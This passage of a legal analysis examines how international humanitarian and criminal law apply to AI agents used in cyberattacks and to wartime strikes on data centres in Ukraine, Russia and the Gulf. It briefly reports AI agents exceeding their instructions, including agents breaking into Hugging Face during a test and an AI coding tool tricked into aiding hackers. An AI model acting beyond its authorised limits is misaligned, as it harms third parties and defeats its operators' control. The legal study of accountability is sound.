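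A state's responsibility is harder to establish if it lets others release the agent. Under the Commission's text, a state is responsible for what private hackers do if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, but outsiders can seldom prove that they did. According to Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes*, Russia uses hacking groups to disable Ukrainian infrastructure and gather military intelligence. Members of such groups can be criminally responsible even if nobody can tie them to the state.

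### What a prosecutor must prove

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals under the Rome Statute, a 1998 treaty. One of the war crimes it lists is launching an attack "in the knowledge that such attack will cause" civilian harm that is "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage anticipated. The ordinary rule of proportionality omits "clearly" and "overall" and does not require knowledge, so a commander who makes a careless forecast can break the rule without committing the crime. The court's Elements of Crimes, a document that helps judges apply the Statute, also requires that the attacker personally judged the harm to be excessive. The Statute includes this crime only for wars between states.

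Most crimes in the Statute require intent and knowledge, which Article 30 defines. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's appeal judges have read the quoted phrase to require virtual certainty, so awareness of a risk is not enough.

This matters for agents that usually work but occasionally fail badly. In the earlier example, an agent would probably disable 500 civilian devices but had a 5 per cent chance of disabling 30,000. The rule of proportionality arguably requires the commander to give that small chance some weight, but the commander would not have known that 30,000 devices would fail. If the loss of 500 is acceptable, a prosecutor has no case under this provision, even if the harm weighted by probability was excessive and the attack unlawful. The chance of at least one large failure reaches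 99 per cent only after about ninety releases, and the prosecutor would then have to persuade the judges to treat all ninety as one attack.

### Whether autonomy leaves a gap

The Statute applies only to human beings, so an agent cannot commit its crimes. *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes* (Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem, 2026), a paper for the British research institute Chatham House, describes an operator who uses AI to identify military networks. The operator has little time to approve the list and cannot check how the software produced it. If the software then attacks a civilian network, the operator is unlikely to be guilty of directing an attack against civilian objects, because the operator neither intended nor foresaw that result.

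They also ask whether an operation that software starts by itself is an attack, since nobody decided on it. Something like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test although nobody had told them to attack any real system. In war, the question could arise if an army released an agent only to copy files and it erased a server instead. The commander could argue that there was no attack to weigh beforehand. That argument would be weak if the army had given the agent the means to erase servers and knew that such agents exceed their instructions, because the erasure would then have been a foreseeable result of the mission.

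The gap in criminal responsibility is real but easy to exaggerate. If a commander orders an agent to shut down hospitals, the agent is the weapon and the commander's intent is clear. When an agent behaves unexpectedly, the limits on criminal liability are the same as when a missile's guidance fails and it hits a house. War crimes law has never covered every breach of IHL, and the state remains responsible for breaches that are not crimes. Agents widen the gap because they regularly behave unexpectedly, and because commanders can delegate to them decisions that soldiers used to make and answer for.

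Wilmshurst and colleagues see limited scope for convicting people who did not know that their system mistook civilians for military targets. Once an army has reports that its agent keeps doing so, ignorance becomes a weaker defence each time it releases the agent again. This gives commanders an incentive not to review what their agents have done, since those who never do are harder to convict.

### Command responsibility and recklessness

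One reply to the responsibility gap is that commanders answer for crimes they failed to stop. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if the commander knew or "should have known" about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent. If Article 28 covered agents, a commander who ignored warnings about an agent's behaviour could go to prison for what the agent did.

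Command responsibility requires a subordinate who has committed a crime. Wilmshurst and colleagues conclude that operators who could not anticipate what their tools would do lacked the necessary intent, so their superior is not liable either. Treating the agent as the subordinate does not help, because it cannot commit a crime and a commander cannot punish it. The doctrine does apply when people misuse agents. If operators knowingly release one against civilian networks and their commander should have noticed, the commander is responsible.

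Recklessness, or consciously taking an unjustified risk, would cover more cases. In the Galić case, over the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges accepted that recklessness can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians under customary law. A national court that applies the customary crime could therefore convict a commander who released an agent with no way to stop it, knowing that it had often broken out of its limits. Article 30 would make such a conviction much harder at the ICC. Galić also concerned snipers and shelling aimed at a civilian population over a long period, so it is unclear whether the ruling extends to an agent aimed at a military server.

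ICC prosecutors could also argue that an indiscriminate attack was intended to target civilians. The Rome Statute contains no general crime of indiscriminate attack, but the court's judges have accepted that such an attack may show this intention and that the weapon used can be evidence of it. The prosecutors' *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025) gives the example of a destructive worm that spreads indiscriminately to many kinds of computer. An agent that an army released onto a commercial cloud with permission to erase anything would be similar. But if an agent with tested limits failed once, prosecutors could not fairly infer from the failure that anyone meant to harm civilians.

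Under these replies, the ICC still could not convict some careless commanders. That is defensible for a court that handles the most serious crimes. States could still make the reckless release of an agent an offence under their own military law.

### The ICC prosecutor's policy

The ICC prosecutor's office published a draft policy on cyber-enabled crimes in March 2025 and the final version on 3 December 2025. In a passage quoted in GMA News' *ICC prosecutor launches policy on probing cyber crimes*, the office says it is ready to prosecute "both the perpetrators and the facilitators" of such crimes. The policy sets out how prosecutors read the Rome Statute, and it does not bind judges or states. It also does not expand the court's jurisdiction, according to CADE's *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes*.

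The draft dealt only briefly with autonomous AI. It placed AI on a spectrum from a mere tool to a possible future system with something like personhood. Tools that produce effects their designers and users neither intended nor foresaw fall in between. The prosecutors said only that they would handle such cases under the same principles as any other, including the rules on intent and on mistakes of fact and law. The ICCBA, the association of lawyers who practise before the court, thought that this did not sufficiently address semi-autonomous or opaque systems, and asked how command responsibility would apply when AI influences human decisions. According to ASIL, the American Society of International Law, the final policy recognises the need to understand how autonomous systems affect responsibility. It does not settle how they do, though judges may be better placed to decide that on the facts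 of a real case.

The policy is more useful on jurisdiction and shared systems. The draft treats a cyber crime as taking place both where the attacker acts and where the harm occurs, but not in every country the data pass through. The court could therefore look at the wiping of modems in Ukraine, Germany, France or Italy, even though Russia has not joined the Statute. Both versions also address attackers who treat civilian and military equipment as a single target. Prosecutors may regard such an attack as indiscriminate if the attackers could have isolated the military part and chose not to. That is the strongest accusation against the KA-SAT attackers, if they could have limited the wiper to Ukraine.

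A trial over KA-SAT alone is still unlikely. The court takes only sufficiently grave cases, and nobody has documented deaths from the loss of the modems. The prosecutors also left open whether an operation that only stops a system from working is an attack, which is the main legal dispute about KA-SAT.

In March 2023 the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court to charge five Russian cyberattacks on Ukrainian infrastructure as war crimes. Lindsay Freeman, a lawyer at the center, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Accountability for Cyber War Crimes* that the court should count loss of function as an attack and treat data as objects. She points out that people now use the word "violence" for harm that is not physical. That is a better argument for changing the law than for convicting someone under it, because a criminal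 court must resolve doubts about a definition in favour of the accused.

Reuters reported in June 2024 that prosecutors at the International Criminal Court were investigating cyberattacks on Ukraine's infrastructure as possible war crimes. They also work with the authorities of seven countries in a joint investigation team on Ukraine. The court has not announced any charges over a cyberattack.

### The warrants over Ukraine's electricity grid

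However, the ICC has issued four warrants over missile strikes on the Ukrainian power system. In March 2024 its judges ordered the arrest of Sergei Kobylash, who commanded Russia's long-range bombers, and Viktor Sokolov, who commanded the Black Sea Fleet. In June they added the former defence minister Sergei Shoigu and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the four were responsible for strikes on power plants and substations between October 2022 and March 2023.

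The warrants include the crime of causing clearly excessive harm. The judges thought that even where an installation might have been a military objective, the expected civilian harm would have been clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. The alleged forms of responsibility include committing the crimes jointly or through others, ordering them, and failing to control the forces that carried them out.

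All four men remain at large. Russia rejects the court's authority, and the court cannot hold a trial without the accused. The warrants show that prosecutors can bring the charge over infrastructure that soldiers and civilians share. But they concern a campaign of about five months in which the commanders could see the effects of each wave of strikes before ordering the next. If someone released an agent only once, a prosecutor would have much less evidence of what that person knew.

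### Companies whose models or servers are used

The ICC can try the people who run a company but not the company itself. To convict them of assisting a crime, a prosecutor must show that they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A cloud provider that rents an army ordinary storage would rarely have that purpose. Neither would an AI company whose model a customer has tricked or misused, as hackers did with Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025. Under British law, a prosecutor need only show that a person intended to assist, even if they did not care whether the crime took place.

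The Statute has a broader provision for people who help a group with a common criminal purpose. They must contribute intentionally, but it is enough that they know the group intends to commit the crime. The prosecutors think this provision may be especially effective against people who facilitate cyber crimes. A contractor who keeps maintaining a military unit's agent after learning that the unit uses it to shut down hospitals would be at real risk of criminal liability. So would an executive who tells staff to ignore reports of this use.

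Executives can also be criminally responsible, as civilian superiors, for their employees' crimes if they knew of them or consciously disregarded information about them. In one precedent, the international tribunal for Rwanda convicted Ferdinand Nahimana, who helped run a radio station, because he did not stop its staff from inciting genocide.

Employees, like other civilians, lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. An engineer who operates an agent for an army during an attack could well be doing so. Under ICRC guidance, civilians who are totally unaware of the role they are playing are not taking a direct part, so someone who improves a general-purpose model without knowing that an army uses it keeps their protection.

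Just Security advises technology companies to consider the risk of complicity when they vet customers. CircleID's *ICC Cyber-Enabled Crimes and DNS Abuse* stresses that the ICC's policy does not regulate internet infrastructure, so operators have no new duties under it. Operators may still hold the best evidence, because when an agent runs on a company's servers, the company may have a record of every instruction and step. That record could show whether a commander knew what the agent was doing.

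### What governments have agreed

Governments have made several statements about human responsibility for military AI. None of the agreed texts is legally binding or contains specific rules for AI agents that conduct cyberattacks.

| Text | Who joined | Does it bind? | Does it cover cyber operations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles on autonomous weapons (2019) | States in the UN's conventional weapons treaty, by consensus, including the United States, Russia and China | No | Barely: they treat hacking as a threat to weapons |
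| Draft text of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons (2026) | The same states are the negotiators | No, as a draft | Mostly not: its definition covers lethal weapons |
| General Assembly resolution on military AI (December 2024) | 159 states voted for it, Russia and North Korea against, and five abstained | No | Its wording is broad enough, but it sets no cyber rules |
| Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy (2023) | More than 50 states, led by the United States, without Russia, China or Iran | No | Its wording is broad enough, but it sets no cyber rules |
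| Declaration of the REAIM summit in Spain (February 2026) | 35 of the 85 states attending, without the United States or China | No | It concerns military AI generally |

The guiding principles contain the clearest statement on responsibility, that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Russia, China and the United States all accepted it, which is good evidence that no major power thinks an agent's autonomy excuses the state. The expert group has since been drafting elements of a possible instrument, under a mandate that ran until the treaty's review conference in November 2026.

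The General Assembly's resolution affirmed that international law applies at every stage of the life of a military AI system, and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. In the Political Declaration, which gives more practical detail, the endorsing states say they should keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command, review it legally, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The last measure suits autonomous agents well, but it would be hard to carry out for an agent that is out of contact inside an enemy's network.

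REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits that began in The Hague in 2023. Reuters reported that the principles agreed at the summit in Spain affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and call for clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. Support has shrunk since the 2024 summit in Seoul, where about 60 states, including the United States, endorsed the text.

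Most of this discussion leaves out cyber agents because diplomats discuss weapons and computer networks in separate talks. Haataja observes that the UN talks on autonomous weapons have centred on autonomy, while those on cyber security have largely ignored it. International criminal law has had even less attention. More than 100 states have set out, individually or through regional bodies, how international law applies to cyber operations, but according to Wilmshurst and colleagues, only Austria's position mentions international criminal law.

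## What warring states have done to commercial networks, and how they justified it

No treaty deals specifically with attacks on cloud data centres or with AI agents that attack networks, so the existing rules will develop largely through what states do in war and, almost as importantly, what they say about it. Since 2022, armies and hackers have attacked a satellite network, Ukraine's largest mobile operator and more than a dozen data centres. The attackers publicly explained some of these attacks.

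### How acts and statements make law

Customary law depends on both what states do and what they believe is lawful, and a drone strike alone does not show what the government believed. A breach therefore does not change a rule by itself. In Nicaragua's case against the United States in 1986, the International Court of Justice said that when a state appears to break a rule but defends itself by claiming an exception, its defence confirms the rule, whether or not the claim is true. A government that bombs a data centre and says the enemy's army was using it therefore supports the ban on attacking civilian objects, even if it is lying. A government that claimed a right to bomb any data centre would challenge the ban, but the law would change only if other states came to accept the claim.

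State practice can also guide the interpretation of a treaty, but only if it shows that the parties agree on what the treaty means. Russia and Ukraine have both joined Additional Protocol I, but their attacks on the same kind of building do not by themselves show such agreement.

A government's silence about an attack is harder to interpret. In 2018 the UN's International Law Commission concluded that a state's failure to react over time may be evidence that it accepts a practice as law, but only if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. For attacks on networks, one of these conditions is often not met. A foreign government may not know whether a building held military servers. It may also keep quiet to protect its intelligence sources or its relations with one side, or because it wants to be free to do the same. Attackers who use code usually deny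 responsibility, so they give no legal reason for what they did. Most governments have also never published a position on what counts as an attack.

The table lists the main cases. The last column gives the reason the attacker, or a group claiming the attack, offered publicly.

| Target and date | Means | Effect on civilians | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viasat's KA-SAT network, February 2022 | Wiper malware | Tens of thousands of lost connections across Europe | None; Russia denies such operations |
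| Kyivstar, December 2023 | Intrusion that destroyed servers | About 24 million subscribers without service for two days | The company served Ukraine's armed forces |
| Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, from 1 March 2026 | Drones | Failures of banking, delivery and other services | To identify the centres' role in supporting the enemy |
| Bank Sepah's data centre in Tehran, 11 March 2026 | Missile, apparently American or Israeli | Unclear | None known |
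| Data centres in Kyiv and other Ukrainian cities, from September 2026 | Mainly drones | Internet problems for about 100,000 households, television channels off air, deaths and injuries | The centres served Ukraine's armed forces and intelligence services |
| Three Yandex data centres in Russia, October 2026 | Drones | Disruption to cloud services, payments, taxis and deliveries | A response in kind to Russian strikes |

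### Attacks by code

On 10 May 2022 Britain, the United States and the European Union blamed Russia for the attack on Viasat, but none of the three alleged a breach of IHL. The EU said Russia had acted against the expectations of responsible state behaviour set by all UN members. Those expectations are voluntary norms. The United States also called Russia's conduct irresponsible, and Britain stressed the harm to ordinary people and businesses.

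This is weak evidence that they thought the operation lawful, because they could condemn Russia without deciding whether wiping a modem is an attack in the legal sense. To accuse Russia of an indiscriminate attack, they would have had to say that it is. The United States had left that question open, and EU members had not agreed on an answer.

Ukraine's defence ministry has been more direct. Colonel Inna Zavorotko, the head of its international law division, considers the operation an indiscriminate attack. In her Lieber Institute post she counts more than 20 governments that attributed the malware to Russia, but attribution only identifies the culprit. She also doubts that Russia gained much, because the Ukrainian armed forces had expected to lose the satellite link and had alternatives from Inmarsat and SpaceX. SpaceX was probably not an alternative on the first morning, since Starlink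 terminals reached Ukraine only days later.

Zavorotko goes furthest on an October 2022 operation in which the Russian hacking group Sandworm tripped circuit breakers at a Ukrainian grid operator while Russia was bombarding the country's infrastructure with missiles. She argues that the operation was disproportionate even if the grid was a lawful target, because the missiles were already doing so much damage that the hackers added too little military advantage to justify the extra harm to civilians. This reasoning is useful because it weighs the additional advantage against the additional harm. But if the blackout and the missiles were a single attack, as her description of an integrated operation suggests, a lawyer would have to weigh their combined harm against their combined advantage. She also states that energy infrastructure is a civilian object, which is too sweeping, because a power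 station that supplies an army can be a military objective.

A group calling itself Solntsepyok claimed the attack on Kyivstar, which Ukraine's security service attributed to Sandworm. The group said it chose the company because it provided communications to Ukraine's armed forces, government agencies and police. The law recognises this kind of justification, since a telephone company's central servers can become a military objective if soldiers' calls pass through them. But the attack also had to be proportionate. It disabled relays for air-raid alerts in a country under regular bombardment, and every interpretation of the proportionality rule would count any deaths the attackers could foresee from this.

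Zavorotko says the Kyivstar attack was part of a Russian policy of terrorising civilians. The Protocol forbids violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror, but she offers no proof of that purpose specific to this attack. The number of people affected is better evidence of how much harm the attackers were willing to cause than of why they attacked.

Less is public about cyber operations in the 2026 war with Iran. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in early March that American cyber and space forces had moved first to disrupt Iran's ability to communicate and respond, but he did not name the networks. If those networks carried military orders, they were lawful targets, and if the Americans only blocked them temporarily, many states would not call the operation an attack. Handala, a group that security researchers link to Iran's intelligence ministry, claimed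 to have wiped devices at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment, in revenge for the bombing of an Iranian school. IHL does not accept revenge as a justification, and being American does not make a company a military objective.

### Iran's strikes in the Gulf and the missile in Tehran

On 1 March 2026 Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards. UNIDIR treats all three as targets and calls the attacks the first documented case of an armed force deliberately attacking commercial data centres. Just Security is more cautious about Bahrain, where a drone reportedly hit something nearby, having either narrowly missed the data centre or been aimed at something else. In the second case, the damage to the centre would be incidental and assessed under the rule of proportionality.

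Amazon reported structural damage and interrupted power, according to The Intercept (2026). People in the Emirates could not use some banking and food-delivery apps, and service there was still disrupted on 11 March. Amazon expected full restoration to take months, according to SMEX, a digital rights organisation in Lebanon. Losing even one building can affect many people. A 2021 fire at a French company's data centre in Strasbourg took more than 3.6 million web pages offline, according to Moffet and Travers.

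Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards had struck the centres to find out how they were helping the enemy's armed forces and intelligence services. An attacker has to find that out before striking. Iran may have had better information than its broadcasters conveyed. If it did not, the attacks on the Emirati centres were unlawful, even if evidence of military use emerges later.

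The threat that followed is harder to defend, because the companies it named were all American but had no military function in common. On 31 March, according to Georgia Tech, Iranian state media announced that Iran would target American companies, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Oracle, Intel, HP and Nvidia. An Iranian drone reportedly struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain the next day, and on 2 April state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai.

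The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (2026) makes the same point about Ukraine's strikes on warehouses belonging to Wildberries, a large Russian online retailer. An attacker may sometimes assess the components of an air defence network together because they share a military function, but the warehouses have only a shareholder in common, which is irrelevant under Article 52.

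Data centres in Iran also came under attack. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, struck a Tehran data centre belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah, according to a *Jerusalem Post* report that Georgia Tech cites. SMEX reports that American and Israeli forces hit at least two data centres in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards. Neither government appears to have explained the strike on the bank's data centre.

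The missile strike may have had the same motive as an earlier cyberattack. In June 2025 hackers calling themselves Predatory Sparrow claimed to have destroyed Bank Sepah's data because the bank financed Iran's missile programme and armed forces. If that was also the reason for the missile strike, its justification depends on the American position that an attacker may target whatever sustains the enemy's war effort, a view most states reject. If the building also ran the Revolutionary Guards' systems, the ordinary test for a military objective would be enough to justify the strike.

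### Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centres

Russia's defence ministry has given a reason for striking nearly every data centre it claims to have hit. *Российская армия нанесла удары по data-центрам в Киеве, сообщили в МО РФ* (Mulko, 2026), an article on the state broadcaster's news site Vesti, reports the ministry's claims about two strikes in Kyiv on 23 September. The ministry said that the NewTelco centre was a key exchange point for the Ukrainian defence ministry's internet traffic, and that United DS processed data and provided international links for Ukraine's intelligence services. Vesti had carried similar claims since 11 September.

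The ministry also said that Datagroup's centre, hit on 25 September, processed and transmitted military intelligence (Sputnik's *Russia Hits DataGroup Data Center in Kiev Providing Ukraine Intel* (2026)). It said it had hit De Novo's centre on 17 September and again on the night of 29 September, and described it as a major internet exchange point working "in the interests of" Ukraine's armed forces (Sputnik's *Russia Hits De Novo Data Processing Center Working for Ukrainian Military* (2026)). By early October the list of targets included centres in several major cities, all "used in the interests of the Ukrainian armed forces", according to Sputnik's *Russia Hits Data Centers in Major Ukrainian Cities* (2026).

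These claims concern the present use of particular buildings, which is the relevant question under Article 52. Armies use commercial data centres, so the claims are plausible. But both Vesti and Sputnik belong to the Russian state, and the ministry's short announcements contain no evidence. The phrase "in the interests of" is also vague. Internet providers pass traffic to one another at exchange points, so almost any large one in Kyiv will carry some military messages. Disabling one may gain Russia little, because the traffic can often take another route.

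The effects on civilians were easier to observe. The Ukrainian government estimated that about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv had internet problems after the strikes of 23 September (Antoniuk, 2026, *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers*). The provider Utels restored service to most customers within about two hours. Pautina, a provider with several damaged sites, temporarily lost nearly half of its network. A third company, Crazy Network, reported outages as far away as the Khmelnytskyi region, in western Ukraine, after a strike on a central traffic exchange.

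Datagroup said all its services kept running from backup sites after the strike of 25 September, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). The strike therefore did little harm to its customers, and it was also of little use to Russia if the army's data moved to the backups too. The next day a strike forced Cosmonova's centre to shut down, interrupting the broadcasts of several television channels. Carrying television broadcasts does not by itself make a data centre a military objective.

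On 27 September Russia said it had struck data centres run by Omega Telecom and Kyivstar, cutting off Ukrainian soldiers' internet and forcing them into a "digital detox" (Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026)).

Several of the centres stood among other buildings or inside offices, and people died in the attacks. The attack of 25 September on Kyiv's Solomianskyi district killed at least three people and injured seven, according to the mayor (TechSpot, *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access*, 2026). Two days later Russian forces hit a data centre in Kyiv twice in one morning and injured three people, two of them children, President Volodymyr Zelensky said (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Russia strikes facility twice, injuring 3 including 2 children*, 2026).

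The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, instead believes Russia intensified the strikes in mid-September to weaken Ukraine's economy, because its army was suffering setbacks and the Kremlin wanted another way to win (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026)). A wish to hurt the economy would not make an attack on a genuine military objective unlawful. The motive would matter if the military use was a pretext, or so slight that disabling the centre offered no real advantage. The breadth of the campaign makes this more likely, but does not prove it for any one building.

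### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

Yandex runs Russia's best-known search engine and one of its largest cloud services. On the night of 7 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck its data centre at Sasovo, in the Ryazan region. They hit another in Kaluga on 9 October and a third in Vladimir that weekend. Two of the three shut down completely, and the other was damaged. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, reports that users had trouble with email, taxis, food orders and payments, and that some smart-home devices stopped working. The strikes also reportedly affected services from more than a dozen other companies, including internet providers and an online psychotherapy service.

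Yandex Cloud had about 64,000 customers but has not said how many lost service. The company said it could hardly estimate when it would restore the equipment. It also changed its terms of service to exclude liability for failures caused by drone strikes, so customers bear more of the cost of an attack.

When reporters asked Zelensky about the strikes, he said, "We always respond in kind." He added that Ukraine had responded to Russian attacks on its data centres, which were continuing. In that statement, he did not mention any Russian military use of Yandex's buildings.

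A lawyer for Ukraine could try to justify the strike on the Sasovo data centre by pointing to its location. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre is inside a machine-tool plant, which Britain has sanctioned since 2024 over its links to Russia's defence sector. At the time of the report, it was unclear whether the drones had been aimed at the plant, the data centre or both. If the plant made parts for weapons, it was probably a military objective, and the damage to Yandex could count as incidental harm. But Zelensky later said that Ukraine had chosen to hit data centres, which makes it less likely that the damage was incidental. This argument also would not cover the strikes on Kaluga and Vladimir.

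Another possible argument for treating the sites as military objectives is that they housed supercomputers. Sasovo reportedly held two of the three that Yandex uses to train AI models, and Vladimir held Galushkin, one of the most powerful in Russia. An army could use such machines, but that alone does not make them military objectives.

Ukraine has made that kind of claim before. After its forces hit Wildberries warehouses on 18 July, Zelensky said the warehouses supplied sanctioned components for drones and navigation equipment. Just Security concludes that, if this was true, they were dual-use objects and lawful targets. Ukraine made no similar claim about Yandex, but it may still have had intelligence about military use, because attackers need not publish what they know. Even so, its public justification for the October strikes is legally weaker than the one it gave in July, and weaker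 than those Russia's defence ministry gives for its own strikes.

### Whether responding in kind can be lawful

Retaliating against a lawful target needs no special justification. If the Russian army was using Yandex's data centres, Ukraine could attack them, subject to proportionality and precautions, even if it chose the timing out of anger. If they were civilian objects, Ukraine would have to justify the attack as a reprisal.

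A reprisal is an act that would normally violate IHL but that a state commits to make its enemy stop its own violations. Michael Schmitt sets out the conditions in the Lieber Institute's *Reprisals in International Humanitarian Law* (2023). The only permissible purpose is to bring the enemy back into compliance, not to punish or take revenge. The state must have no other means left and must warn the enemy in some way. The harm must not be excessive compared with the enemy's violation, though it need not be of the same kind. Only the highest political or military authorities may order a reprisal, and it must end once the enemy complies.

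Even a reprisal that meets every condition is unlawful if a treaty forbids it. Article 52 of the Protocol prohibits reprisals against civilian objects, and it binds both Russia and Ukraine. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it reserved a right to respond to serious and deliberate attacks on civilians or civilian objects with reprisals the ban would otherwise prohibit. So if Yandex's centres were civilian objects, Russia's earlier strikes did not entitle Ukraine to hit them.

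Ukraine would have had trouble with some of the general conditions for reprisals too. In his remark, Zelensky did not say that the strikes would stop if Russia stopped. Euromaidan Press' *Russia and Ukraine justify their strikes the same way* quotes his warning on 10 May that a return to full-scale warfare would bring "immediate and tangible" sanctions, his word for drone and missile strikes. On 25 June he announced that he had approved a 40-day operation. These statements show that the president himself was directing such responses, as the law of reprisals requires. But he made them months before Russia's campaign against data centres and did not threaten a response to it.

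Ukraine would find it easier to show that its violations were proportionate to Russia's. Russia had damaged at least six Ukrainian data centres in attacks that killed people, whereas Yandex reported no injuries at Sasovo or Kaluga.

Russia continued its attacks, and on 19 October its defence ministry announced another strike on Datagroup's centre in Kyiv (Sputnik's *Russia Pounds Military Sites and Data Processing Center in Kiev* (2026)). Schmitt warns that reprisals can spiral in this way, because a government that sincerely believes its original attack was lawful may see the reprisal as an unprovoked violation and respond with a reprisal of its own. Russia says the Ukrainian centres were military, so by its account Ukraine had no violation to retaliate for.

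Vladimir Putin also used the language of retaliation when he defended Russia's strikes on Ukraine's electricity grid: "Yes, we are doing this. But who started it?" Schmitt considers it untenable to justify those strikes as reprisals. The same standard applies to Zelensky's answer about Yandex, even though Russia started the war.

Iran is in a different position because it never ratified the Protocol. Whether customary law forbids reprisals against civilian objects is disputed. Schmitt thinks that it protects civilians but not every civilian object, and the United States has called the Protocol's bans counterproductive because they remove a deterrent. Iran might therefore have had more room than Ukraine to use reprisals, but only in response to a violation of IHL. The American and Israeli decision to go to war may have broken the UN Charter, but that would not be a violation of IHL. Whether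 a state may direct reprisals at its enemy's partners is also doubtful. The ICRC says that it may not, and everyone agrees that neutral states are exempt, so reprisals against the Emirates and Bahrain would have been hard to justify. In any case, Iranian state television did not describe the strikes as reprisals.

### How other governments reacted

In March 2026 the UN Security Council condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours, with Russia and China abstaining. The resolution concerned the bombardment as a whole, so it is little guide to how its supporters would classify a data centre. Governments outside the war in Ukraine appear to have published few legal views on the strikes against Datagroup or Yandex. Scholars have filled part of the gap. For example, *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the justifications that Russia and Ukraine gave.

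Other governments' silence about these strikes does not amount to approval. Ukraine's allies had reason not to criticise it during the war, and a foreign government could seldom check what a server in Kyiv or Vladimir was doing. The strikes were also only weeks old. If armies go on bombing commercial data centres for years and governments that know the facts never object, their silence will be stronger evidence of acceptance.

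The defenders responded mostly with practical measures. Ukrainian officials said they were moving equipment underground, copying data to the cloud and relocating some infrastructure abroad. Russia's digital minister said his ministry and the defence ministry were discussing how to protect Yandex's sites. These measures fit the defender's duty to protect civilians, although neither government is known to have said that the law required them. Moving servers abroad also exposes people in the host country to attack if the army's files are moved too.

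### Targets, proportionality and autonomy

The practice supports the existing rule on targets more than the destruction might suggest. Russia's defence ministry, the hackers who claimed the Kyivstar attack and Zelensky in July all cited the targets' military use. Under the International Court of Justice's reasoning, such claims confirm that a target must be a military objective, and they give some support to the view that a commercial data centre can become one. They do not show how much military use is enough, because none of the attackers gave details. Iran's threat against a list of companies and Zelensky's remark about Yandex fit the rule badly, but neither Iran nor Zelensky claimed a right to attack civilian objects, so the statements are closer to breaches, or to careless explanations, than to proposals for a new rule.

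In their announcements, the attackers said almost nothing about proportionality and never stated what civilian harm they expected or why it was acceptable. Zavorotko publicly weighed harm against advantage, but she was judging Russia's operation. Commanders may have made such assessments in secret, as most armies do, so the lack of published reasoning is not evidence that they ignored the rule. But without that reasoning, the strikes cannot settle the open questions, such as whether 100,000 households losing internet access counts as harm at all. The deaths in Kyiv count as harm on every view, so proportionality is more pressing there than at Yandex, where the documented harm was almost entirely lost services.

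The warring states did not cite autonomy when they justified these attacks. Russia's ministry credited the operators of its Geran drones, and the Shahed drones that Iran used normally fly to coordinates that people enter before launch. Nobody has publicly justified an attack in which an AI agent chose the network, so these cases do not directly show how states think the law applies to such an attack.

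In the most defensible justifications, the attacker names a building and says what the enemy was doing there. A commander who orders an AI agent to find and disable whatever supports the enemy cannot give such a reason when releasing the agent, because nobody yet knows which building it will target. If the agent's operators learned what a server was for only after the agent had disabled it, their explanation would resemble the one on Iranian state television.
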